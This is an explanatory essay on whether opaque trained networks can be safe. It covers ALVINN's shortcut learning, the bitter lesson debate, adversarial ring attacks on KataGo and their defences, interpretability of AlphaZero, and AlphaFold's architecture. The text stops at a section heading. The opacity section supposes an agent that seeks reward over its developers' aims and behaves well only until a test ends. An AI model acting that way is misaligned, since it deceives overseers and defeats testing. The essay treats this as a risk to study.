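# Whether opaque black-box training can produce safe general AI, and the case for building prior knowledge into architectures

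## What black-box training is, and what it means to build knowledge in

Black-box training automatically and repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside an artificial neural network until the network scores well at a task. Developers choose the task, the data and the general shape of the network. They do not specify how the finished network performs the task, and they usually do not know afterwards. Developers make today's most capable AI systems this way, including large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots, which first learn to predict the next piece of a text.

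Researchers disagree about whether a general-purpose AI made like this can be safe. Some think it is enough to test such systems and examine their internals after training. Others want human knowledge, explicit structure or a worked-out theory built into the architecture from the start. The disagreement depends on some basic facts about how networks learn, most of which can be seen on a small scale in a driving experiment from 1991.

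### A van that steered by the grass

Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a neural network to steer a vehicle by watching a person drive. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) describes the network, which he named ALVINN. A video camera supplied an image of 30 by 32 points. Each of those 960 points fed five intermediate or "hidden" units, and each hidden unit fed thirty output units, which stood for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The network therefore had 4,950 connections, each with a number called its weight.

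To train ALVINN, a person drove for about five minutes at about four miles an hour while the computer adjusted the network's weights to bring its output closer to the driver's steering. Nobody wrote rules about roads. Under the older approach, a programmer had to decide which features of a road mattered, write a detector for each, and write a procedure for converting their positions into a steering command. A German system of that kind followed painted lines at up to 60 miles an hour, but only on highways. ALVINN could learn a dirt track or a suburban street just as readily, because the network learned the useful features during training.

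A network trained on two miles of divided highway learned to steer by the grass beside the road, a cue no one would have chosen. It drove by itself for about four miles, then reached a bridge with concrete barriers along its edge and swerved so hard that the safety driver had to take over. Pomerleau (1992), in *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, traces the swerve to the missing grass. Along the training stretch, the strip to the left of the road was always grass, which appeared as a dark triangle in the upper left corner of the image. The triangle grew as the vehicle drifted left, so its size was a good guide to how far to turn right. The network came to depend on the corners of the image and largely ignored the road in the middle. In a set of test images, the steering error more than doubled on those where a guardrail replaced the grass.

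Pomerleau first tried to fix the fault with a standard remedy, adding random speckle to the training images, but the network got worse because the speckle hid the thin lane markings and left the large patch of grass visible. He also reasoned that a longer training drive would not have fixed the problem. Because bridges are rare, a network that steers by the grass and makes a few large mistakes on bridges can have a lower total error than one that ignores the grass.

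The remedy that worked used Pomerleau's knowledge of roads. Roadside objects come and go, appear as compact patches of fairly even brightness, and mostly sit towards the edges of the picture. He wrote a procedure that painted such patches into the training images, or painted over existing ones, three times out of four. The retrained network drove 21.2 miles on the same highway, then a distance record for autonomous driving, and stopped only when the width of the road changed. Pomerleau had considered building the same knowledge into the architecture instead of the training images, by cutting some of the network's connections to the image, but decided against it because he could not tell in advance exactly which points would mislead the network.

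### Weights, gradients and rewards

Each unit in such a network multiplies each incoming number by the weight on that connection, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function that keeps the result within bounds. The network's skill is stored in these weights. Improving them requires a measure of error, which researchers call the loss. ALVINN's loss was the gap between its thirty output values and a target pattern whose values were highest at the human's steering direction and lower on either side.

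Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. For every weight it works out whether a slight increase would make the loss rise or fall, and by how much, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that makes it fall. For a loss L and a weight w, each step is

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step and ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss as that weight changes. An algorithm called back-propagation obtains all the slopes in one backward pass through the network. ALVINN's computer went through about fifty rounds of this on a changing stock of 200 road images. Large models have billions of weights and far more data, but the principle is the same.

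The loss depends only on the outputs. On the training road, a network that steered by the grass would have produced nearly the same outputs as one that steered by the lane markings, and so received nearly the same score. Pomerleau could not have told from the score which of the two he had. The difference showed only at the bridge, where the two methods produced different outputs.

ALVINN was trained on images that each came with a correct answer, which is called supervised learning. Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead. The system tries something, a grader or the environment returns a reward, and training makes the behaviour that earned the reward more likely. A system trained this way can discover methods that no person has demonstrated, as some game programs have done by playing against themselves. But as with supervised learning, the training doesn't specify which method the system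 should use. It strengthens any behaviour that earns a reward, including behaviour that exploits a flaw in the grader.

### Counting the functions that fit

When many methods fit the training data equally well, a learner's prior knowledge, or inductive bias, determines which one it ends up with. Inductive bias is whatever makes the learner prefer some solutions before it has seen any data. It can come from the architecture, explicit rules, or built-in concepts. A simple counting example shows why every learner needs it.

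A question with three yes-or-no inputs, each written as 0 or 1, has eight possible input combinations, from 000 to 111. A rule assigns "yes" or "no" to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. If a learner has seen the right answers for six combinations, four rules still fit, one for each way of filling in the two remaining answers. Two of these rules give "yes" and two give "no" on each unseen combination, so the six examples give an unbiased learner no information about the other two answers.

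Suppose the learner now assumes that only the number of ones matters, so that 001, 010 and 100 must all get the same answer. The number of ones can be zero, one, two or three, which leaves 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 of the 256 rules. Four examples, one for each number of ones, are then enough to identify the rule and answer every unseen case. Without the assumption, the learner could infer nothing about unseen cases, however many examples it had seen.

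The gain depends on whether the assumption is correct. Suppose the true rule is "yes if the first digit is 1", and the four examples are 000, 001, 011 and 111.

| Input | Number of ones | Status | True answer | Learner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | example | no | no |
| 001 | 1 | example | no | no |
| 011 | 2 | example | no | no |
| 111 | 3 | example | yes | yes |
| 010 | 1 | unseen | no | no |
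| 100 | 1 | unseen | yes | no |
| 101 | 2 | unseen | yes | no |
| 110 | 2 | unseen | yes | no |

Exactly one rule fits all the examples, so they give no sign that it is wrong. Yet it gets three of the four unseen inputs wrong, while coin tosses would get two wrong on average. A fifth example could expose the mistake, because none of the sixteen rules fits if 100 gets "yes" while 001 gets "no". Someone who knows the learner's assumption can look for such an example, but if nobody has written the assumption down, finding one is a matter of luck.

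The number of possible rules grows very quickly with the number of inputs. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) uses seven inputs instead of three. That gives 128 cases and about 3 × 10³⁸ rules, and some 2 × 10¹⁹ rules still fit after 64 examples. A learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance on the other 64 cases. Ordinary neural networks do much better than chance when the true rule is simple, which means the networks themselves are biased towards simple rules. To test this, Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by changing the spread of a network's random starting weights. Both versions fitted the training examples perfectly, but the one with the weaker bias made significantly more mistakes on unseen cases when the true rule was simple. Both did badly on very complex rules.

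The "no free lunch" theorem shows that, averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems, every learner scores 50% on examples it has not seen. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that this does not prove, as people often claim, that each kind of problem needs its own specially built learner. They point out that nearly all of the problems in the average are patternless noise, while real data have a great deal of structure in common, and a general preference for simplicity suits most of it. As evidence, they fed tables of airline delays and advertisement clicks, rearranged as pictures, to networks designed for photographs. The networks still favoured the correct labels over random ones.

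Every working system has prior knowledge, so a "blank slate" is not really an option. The open questions are how specific that knowledge should be, who puts it there, and whether anyone can say what it is. A preference for simple rules is also a weak guarantee of good behaviour. In the bridge example, following one large dark triangle was plausibly a simpler rule than finding several thin lines, but it was the wrong rule. Goldblum and colleagues keep their question separate from how a model performs on inputs unlike its training data, which is the problem the bridge illustrates.

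### The bitter lesson and its critics

The best-known case against specific built-in knowledge is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton looks back over seventy years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit computation prove most effective in the long run, by a large margin. Chess researchers spent years encoding human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. The same thing happened in Go two decades later, with learning from self-play added to search. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. On Sutton's account, built-in knowledge helped at first in each case and satisfied the researchers who added it, but later it stopped helping and even hindered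 progress, because it made methods more complicated and less able to use computing power as it got cheaper.

In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton argues for building in "the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity", with search and learning as the chief examples. His thesis is therefore not "scale is all you need", though people often reduce it to that. He would leave out ready-made ideas about space, objects, other agents or symmetries. His own example from computer vision fits poorly with that list. He writes that modern vision networks keep only convolution and certain invariances, but convolution itself relies on human knowledge about space. It applies the same small detector at every position in an image because a cat remains a cat when it moves to the left.

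The lesson is also only a generalisation from history, and Sutton grants that knowledge and computation need not conflict, though he says they tend to in practice. It concerns performance, and the essay contains no argument about whether people can understand or trust the winning systems.

In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Anna Rogers (2026) argues that language models support Sutton's lesson much less than people assume. Sutton's target was the knowledge of the researchers who design a system. That leaves a large loophole for knowledge in the training data, and language models get theirs from text that people wrote. A program can generate unlimited chess or Go games of uniform quality without human effort, but text has to come from people. In her view, having one model write text for another does not remove this dependence, because the first model also learned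 from people. It can supply more examples of a format such as a summary, but it cannot generate the facts. Rogers adds that developers now choose training data to do well on particular benchmarks, which she likens to the old practice of writing patterns by hand, with hundreds of samples standing in for each pattern.

Sutton concedes much of this. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he calls language models a way of "putting in lots of human knowledge" as well as a way of using massive computation. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the lesson. Patel asked why a language model could not be the starting point for learning from experience, and noted that models trained on text and then by reward had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical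 Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is closer to computation, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. He also allowed that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but said it has always turned out badly in practice, perhaps because researchers get attached to it. Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

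Starting without human knowledge takes far more computation, and Andrew Trask tries to estimate how much in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, a reply to the interview. Evolution took billions of years and something like 10³⁰ organisms to produce human abilities. Counting the neural activity along the way, Trask suggests that repeating the process might take more than 10⁵⁰ operations, compared with roughly 10²⁶ for a current model. Learning from text lets a model inherit the results with much less computation. Even infants do not start from nothing, since evolution has already fitted their brains for learning language.

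The estimate is very rough, and it is for rerunning evolution, which Sutton does not propose. A well-designed learner might need far less. Still, the gap is 24 orders of magnitude, so even if the estimate is far off, it seems that any practical system will inherit a great deal from somewhere. Rogers limits her own objection to cases where human knowledge is a large part of what the model has to capture. She says it applies less to physics or pure logic, where the world or a proof checker can supply the right answer.

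How a system gets its knowledge may matter more for safety than how much it gets. Someone who builds a rule into an architecture knows what the rule is, whereas a developer who trains a model on a large part of the internet adds an enormous amount of human knowledge but cannot list it or locate it in the model.

### Three things "opaque" can mean

People who call neural networks opaque may mean that the weights are unreadable, that the behaviour is unpredictable, or that the aims are unknown. A system can have one of these problems without the others.

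The most literal kind of opacity is that people can't read a model's weights. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that anyone who looks inside a modern model finds "vast matrices of billions of numbers" that somehow carry out cognitive tasks. Interpretability is the study of how a trained model computes its outputs, in terms that people can understand and test. Researchers call it post-hoc when they apply it to a model after ordinary training, and they call a model interpretable by design when its architecture or training keeps its workings readable from the outset. Pomerleau did post-hoc work in 1992, and he insisted in his thesis that neural networks "are not just black boxes". He drew each hidden unit's weights as a grid of light and dark squares and could see, for instance, that one unit responded to a road on the left and pushed the steering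 to the left. Yet even in this network of a few thousand weights, he found another unit with strong weights along the right edge of the image that he called puzzling and could not fit into his explanation.

Opacity is different from unpredictability. Over three runs along a campus path, ALVINN kept the vehicle within 6.9 centimetres of the centre on average. Someone could have used that record to predict its next run on that path, or in similar conditions, without looking at the network's weights. A programmer, meanwhile, may understand every line of a program and still have to run it to find out what it does.

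Unknown aims are a problem only in systems that can sensibly be described as pursuing something. ALVINN turned an image into a steering angle and had no meaningful goals, but an AI agent that plans and acts over many steps can sensibly be described as having them. One worrying possibility is reward seeking, in which the system aims at whatever its grader rewards, even where that differs from what its users or developers want. Two agents with different aims could behave identically in every test, just as steering by grass and steering by lane markings looked identical on the training road. An agent that can recognise a test may also have a reason to behave well until the test is over.

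Amodei links all three by arguing that because people do not understand a model's internal mechanisms, they cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour that its creators never intended, and so they struggle to rule it out. His argument seems too strong for familiar conditions, where a track record supports predictions well enough. It is much more persuasive for new conditions, and for a system whose good record might be a product of its aims.

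### From opacity to danger

In *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, Grace, Young and Hart (2024) set out an argument from opacity to catastrophe in four premises. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects.

So far, people have developed technology largely by understanding the relevant mechanisms. Grace and colleagues themselves point out an exception, which is that much drug development appears to go by trial and error, with little understanding of how the drug works. Doctors prescribe such drugs, and patients are on the whole better off. This is a counterexample to any claim that people can't safely use what nobody understands.

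The medical example helps AI developers only in some cases, though. A clinical trial is informative because its patients resemble those who will later take the drug, and because being tested does not change how a drug acts. The first condition did not hold for Pomerleau's network, since the two miles of grassy roadside it was trained on did not resemble a bridge. The second might not hold for an agent with unknown aims, which could act differently during a test. Where both conditions do hold, as with a network that sorts images of a kind it has seen by the million, the comparison with medicine looks fair, and testing can provide most of the evidence that the system is safe.

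Developers start with a random system and repeatedly modify it towards the behaviour they want, so they do not understand the mechanisms it ends up using. This is hard to dispute as a description of the moment when training finishes. Interpretability researchers and their critics disagree about whether developers can come to understand those mechanisms later.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that systems with unknown mechanisms are more likely to have undesired consequences than well-understood ones. The swerve at the bridge illustrates this clearly, but one example can't show how often such failures happen. Machines regularly surprise the engineers who understand them, and some opaque things are dependable. The computer scientist Pierre Baldi makes the second point in Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016), where he says that people trust their brains all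 the time and have no idea how brains work. One answer is that people have very long experience of other people, whose brains and basic motives resemble their own. They have no comparable experience of a new kind of trained network, and each new generation of models makes some of the old experience obsolete.

The last premise is that if such systems are powerful, the undesired consequences may be catastrophic. A fault in ALVINN could put one vehicle into a barrier, but the same sort of fault in a system that runs many other systems could do far more harm. Grace and colleagues note that the argument contains no estimate of how large the risk is. It gives a reason to think that AI is riskier than technology people understand, but an unusually high risk may still be small in absolute terms. Someone could accept every premise and put the chance of disaster at one in ten or one in a million without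 contradiction.

### Three questions in one dispute

The question "Should AI have more human knowledge built in?" combines three questions, and the answers can differ from one system to the next.

Sutton argues that built-in knowledge helps a system's ability for a while. It helped a great deal in Pomerleau's work, where a model of roadside clutter extended a drive from four miles to 21.

Building knowledge into a system does not necessarily help people understand it. A designer can fix part of an architecture for excellent reasons and leave everything else to training, including the part that makes the decisions. In ALVINN's case, built-in knowledge helped somewhat. After the retraining, the weights from the corners of the image had shrunk and the hidden units had come to detect mainly the line along the left of the lane, which made the network's method easier to recognise.

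Amodei thinks that many of the risks of AI would be much easier to deal with if people could understand how the models work inside. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, written in response by someone who used to hold the view it criticizes, disputes that looking inside models is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. Pomerleau's experience partly supports both views. Studying the network told him why it had swerved and what kind of training would stop it, but he first learned of the fault from a road test, with a safety driver ready to take the wheel.

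## Board games: self-taught programs and their hidden flaws

Chess and Go are Sutton's best-known evidence that general methods beat built-in human knowledge. Results on playing ability mostly support his view, although the winning programs kept using human knowledge for longer than people often assume. Results on reliability are more troubling, because researchers found that a Go program far stronger than any professional loses almost every game to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

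### What Deep Blue and AlphaZero started with

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, combined massive search with extensive human chess knowledge. Its search method, alpha-beta, looks ahead on the assumption that each side will pick its best move, and skips any line that one side could provably avoid. When the search has to stop, a hand-written formula scores the position it has reached.

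*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the formula used to evaluate positions in Stockfish, an open-source chess program that in 2016 had much the same design as Deep Blue. Experts chose features such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety and gave each one a weight, and the program added up the results. Chess knowledge also guided the search, through rules about which moves to examine first and which lines to abandon early, and a book of openings supplied the first moves. Deep Blue therefore shows how much search can add to human knowledge, but not that search can replace it.

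AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, is a much cleaner case. It had no hand-written formula, no opening book and no human games to learn from. Its developers did give it the complete rules, which it used to work out the position after any sequence of moves and to score finished games. They also matched the network's inputs and outputs to the grid of the board. For chess, the input was 119 eight-by-eight layers that recorded where each type of piece had stood over the last eight positions, along with details such as castling rights. The only other things they supplied were minor details such as a cap on game length and the typical number of legal moves, which set how much randomness went into exploration.

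AlphaZero's network was convolutional, so it used the same detectors everywhere on the board. This suits Go, whose rules are the same at every point, better than chess, where pawns move in only one direction and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. AlphaZero still mastered chess. When Silver and colleagues replaced the grid of possible chess moves with a plain list, training was slightly slower and the final result was almost identical. Evidently, a built-in assumption that fits imperfectly is not always a serious handicap, at least with this much training.

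AlphaZero's developers trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, points out that AlphaZero's method is general, but a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

### One turn of AlphaZero's training loop

AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. For any position, its network outputs a probability for each move, written **p**, and an estimate v of the result, between −1 and +1, where +1 is a win for the player to move. For example, it might give three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and estimate v at 0.1, which is close to even.

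AlphaZero then runs a Monte Carlo tree search, with 800 simulations for each move during training. Each simulation follows one line of play, favouring moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good positions so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. The network evaluates the position at the end of the line, and AlphaZero includes that value in the average for every move in the line. Suppose the first move looks natural but loses a piece four moves later. Later simulations choose it less often, and the three moves end up with 200, 560 and 40 visits. Dividing by 800 gives new probabilities, **π** = (0.25, 0.70, 0.05), which are usually better than the network's original probabilities because they take account of what happens next.

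AlphaZero picks its move according to **π**, and does the same for both sides until the game ends. The rules then supply the true result z, which is +1, 0 or −1. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a bad forecast. If the player to move went on to win, it is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The middle term penalises the difference between the network's move probabilities and those from the search. It is 1.09 in the example and would fall to its minimum of 0.75 if the two matched. The last term discourages large weights. After many such updates, the network's first guess comes closer to what previously took 800 simulations to find, so the next search starts from better guesses and finds better moves.

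The formula contains nothing about chess. After training for nine hours on 44 million games against itself, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's machine-learning chips and Stockfish on 64 processor threads, so the match doesn't show exactly how much of the result was due to the method and how much to the hardware.

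### How Stockfish came back

Volunteers rebuilt AlphaZero's method as an open-source program, Leela Chess Zero, which beat Stockfish in two finals of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), in 2019 and early 2020. Stockfish regained the title that July, 53.5 to 46.5, still using its hand-written formula for evaluating positions, and its developers added a learned evaluation a month later.

Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes a small "efficiently updatable neural network" (NNUE) that takes basic facts about a position and returns a score, which the alpha-beta search uses in place of the old formula's. Developers trained it on the scores that moderately deep searches had given to millions of positions. A typical chess move changes little on the board, so the program can reuse most of its previous calculation and run quickly on an ordinary processor. In a test of 60,000 games,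 the new version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, scoring 63% of the points. Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, reported that the network halved Stockfish's speed, though it still searched more than 50 million positions a second.

Silver and colleagues had given a reason to doubt that this combination would work so well. Alpha-beta search picks out the single best line, so one large error by the network can decide the move, whereas AlphaZero's search averages many evaluations, so the errors tend to cancel. The reasoning was plausible, but Stockfish's results suggest that a fast enough search can work well despite the errors.

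Stockfish has won every TCEC season since. It beat Leela by 57.5 to 42.5 in 2025, and in 2026 it beat a newcomer called Reckless by 59 to 41, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. But Chessdom also reported that Leela finished a point ahead of Stockfish in a TCEC event with a different format.

Stockfish 16.1 dropped the hand-written formula and relied entirely on the learned evaluator, as the bitter lesson predicts. But human engineering still helps in other parts of the program. The search contains many hand-designed shortcuts. For Stockfish 18 the developers added inputs that mark which pieces are under threat, and for Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, they cut some of those as redundant and added inputs for pairs of pawns. Much of the evaluator's knowledge comes from Leela, a large self-taught network. The developers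 used a strong version of it to score the hundreds of billions of positions on which they train their own network, which is small enough for a very fast search.

Stockfish's developers also have a good way of deciding which human ideas to keep. They test each change in tens of thousands of games and accept it only if the results justify it. This seems a reasonable answer to Sutton's worry that researchers become attached to the knowledge they put in.

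The switch to a learned evaluator made Stockfish harder to interpret. Anyone could see from the old formula that a position had scored badly because of, say, an exposed king, while the network returns only a number. This loss may be smaller than it seems, because the formula explained only the scores of single positions. Stockfish chose its moves by comparing many millions of positions, which no one could follow by eye.

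### A weak opponent that beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player removes an opponent's connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does, but with some hand-made inputs added.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. They could feed positions to KataGo's network and see its outputs, but they had no access to its weights. The attacking program started from random weights and played against frozen copies of KataGo, first an early, weak version and then stronger ones. It learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

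The first attack exploited the way a Go game ends, which is when both players pass in a row. The attacker got KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo had trained on, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. This could be dismissed as a scoring technicality, so Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 of its games.

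The researchers repeated the training against the patched program and got an attack that did not involve passing. The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and that estimate often collapses just one move before the capture.

The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Yet even novices could beat the attacker when Wang and colleagues put it on a public server.

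People can copy the trick. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, though a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players have used the trick to beat several other leading Go programs.

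KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it for practice and analysis, but Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited the flaw before. Years of excellent play had not revealed a mistake that a beginner could learn to punish. The flaw probably has a similar cause to the failure of Pomerleau's van at the bridge. Large rings were probably so rare in KataGo's games against itself that misjudging them brought almost no penalty in training.

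### Three attempts at a repair

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the training games (0.08% at first) from positions in which the ring attack was under way. Within months, the original attacker lost all 50 games in a test, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the repaired program, which searched 4,096 positions a move.

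Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of that repair and two defences of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which information can pass directly between any two parts of the board. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

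| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, from the last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
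| Vision transformer | ring, with small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine rounds helped somewhat. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions a move, but only 4% at 4,096. In each round KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest attacker more than 95% of the time, but the next attacker would then win again by changing the size or position of the ring, or the stones inside it. A person would hardly notice these changes and would find every version equally easy to stop. The network seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea of a ring.

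The transformer experiment tested whether the network's architecture was at fault. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolution caused the flaw by encouraging the network to judge a group's safety from small patches of the board, which doesn't work for a large ring. Tseng and colleagues' transformer reached roughly the level of top human players when it searched deeply, and won two of three games against professionals, but it was also vulnerable to the ring attack. They conclude that convolution is not the cause, though they allow that a much deeper transformer or some other architecture might cope. The cause may instead be self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that share its blind spots.

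Building in explicit human knowledge had mixed results. The rule against early passing completely stopped the attack it targeted, because the researchers could say exactly what was going wrong, but it gave no protection against a fault they had not yet found. The attack with the gift of two stones relies on a rule of Go that forbids repeating an earlier position. KataGo's designers had built in an input that marks the moves this rule makes illegal, but the program still gave away the stones, and the rule then barred it from recapturing. Giving a network a correct fact does not ensure that training will teach it to use the fact well. None of the three defences supplied an explicit description of rings, so these experiments leave open whether that would have helped.

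Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might yet produce a secure Go program. The main obstacle is the computation needed to find the attacks, which in their nine rounds was 18 times the amount needed to learn to resist them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that uses less computation and searches for situations that expose a program's weaknesses without training an attacker. If it works on Go, it could make finding attacks less of an obstacle.

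### Reading AlphaZero's chess concepts

AlphaZero's chess network is partly readable. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021; journal version 2022) probed it for a broad range of human chess concepts. To probe a network, researchers record its internal activity on many positions and check whether a simple formula can recover a concept, such as a threat to the king, from that activity alone. Probing different layers at different stages of training showed when and where each concept appeared. AlphaZero was trained without human games, yet it came to represent many of the ideas that human players use. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network relies on it when choosing a move.

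Probing can find only the concepts that somebody thinks to look for. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in PNAS in 2025) describes a search for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. The researchers took complex positions from AlphaZero's training history and extracted candidate concepts from the network's internal activity, without naming any in advance. They kept only candidates that they could teach to another AI system and that drew on patterns found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. Then they gave example positions to four of the world's leading grandmasters, and all four became better at solving positions of the same kind. The sample was very small, and getting better at selected positions may not make someone a stronger player. Still, the result is good evidence that people can learn something new from the internal activity of a black-box system.

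This method would have been little help with KataGo, whose flaw was that it lacked a concept amateurs have. A probe for rings might have exposed the gap, but only someone who already suspected a problem with rings would have thought to build one. Once they had a working attack, Wang and colleagues looked inside KataGo by comparing positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed the ring or broke it. They found that a few parts of one late layer responded very differently to the two positions. This showed them where to look next but did not explain the mistake.

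### From games to general AI

AlphaZero could play 44 million games of chess because the rules let it simulate any move and grade every result without error. Few activities outside games allow both. A hospital can't rerun its decisions millions of times to see which turned out well, and people disagree about how to score the outcomes. AlphaZero's success is therefore strong evidence that a program can do without human knowledge when it has an exact simulator and an exact score, but much weaker evidence that a general AI could.

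Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easiest places to make a system robust. The programs play far better than people, an attacker can only place stones or pass, and becoming harder to exploit doesn't conflict with playing well. They expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in more open-ended tasks if simple defences fail in Go.

That inference calls for caution because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. A program trained only on games against itself learns from a much narrower range of data than a language model, so it may have stranger gaps. The attackers could also practise for as long as they liked against a fixed opponent, whereas a company can watch for attacks and update its system. That protection is limited, however, because people who learned the ring trick from published games went on to beat programs they had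 never had access to. The Go results are convincing evidence that a program with superhuman average performance can still make elementary mistakes, but they are weaker evidence of how often a general AI would make them.

KataGo's developers trained it to win at Go, a goal they could state exactly, so its loss came from poor judgement rather than a badly specified goal. The exact score made the loss obvious. An AI that gives medical or political advice could make an equally basic mistake with equal confidence, and there might be no final score to reveal it.

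## Protein structure: geometry built into a network, then taken out

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids from a gene, but finding the shape by experiment often takes months or years. AlphaZero could generate as much training data as it needed by playing games, whereas a program that predicts protein shapes has to learn mainly from structures that experimenters have solved. In 2021, those structures covered about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences.

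With so few examples, built-in knowledge ought to help. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, published in 2021, had a great deal of geometry and biology built into its architecture. AlphaFold 3, published in 2024, dropped much of that and was more accurate. Comparing the two is close to a controlled test of built-in knowledge in a working scientific system, but DeepMind also changed the training data and the range of molecules, so the improvement can't be attributed to any single change.

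### What DeepMind built into AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 became known for its results at CASP14, a blind contest in 2020 in which teams predicted protein structures that experimenters had solved but not yet released. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms (ten-millionths of a millimetre), compared with 2.8 for the next best entry. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

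The program first looks up related proteins in other organisms and lines up their sequences. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together across many species are probably close together in space. During training, DeepMind hid parts of the aligned sequences and had the network fill them in, which encouraged it to learn such patterns without being given a statistic for measuring them. Accuracy drops substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, while going beyond 100 adds little.

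AlphaFold 2 also keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, describing how the two are related. The entries have to be consistent with one another. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 4 from C, then A and C must be between 1 and 9 ångströms apart. The designers therefore made the network revise each entry by way of the triangles it belongs to. Leaving out some details of the version that Moradzadeh, Fauber and colleagues (2026) give in *Triangles Are All You Need*, one such revision to the entry for amino acids i and j is

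g(i,j) × Σₖ p(i,k) × q(j,k)

For each pair of amino acids i and j, the network goes through each possible third amino acid k, multiplies a number computed from entry (i,k) by one computed from entry (j,k), and adds up the products. The factor g controls how much of the total the network keeps. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has a million such entries and requires a billion products, so this step is among the most computationally demanding in the program.

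The formula brings together the entries to which the rule about distances applies, but it does not enforce the rule. The network learns how to use those entries during training. It also learns much of the chemistry this way. AlphaFold 2 forms hydrogen bonds correctly without being given a formula for scoring them. While assembling a structure, it often breaks the links of the chain so that the pieces can move freely, and a conventional physics program repairs them at the end. The repair removes impossible geometry but does not make the prediction more accurate.

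### Invariance and equivariance

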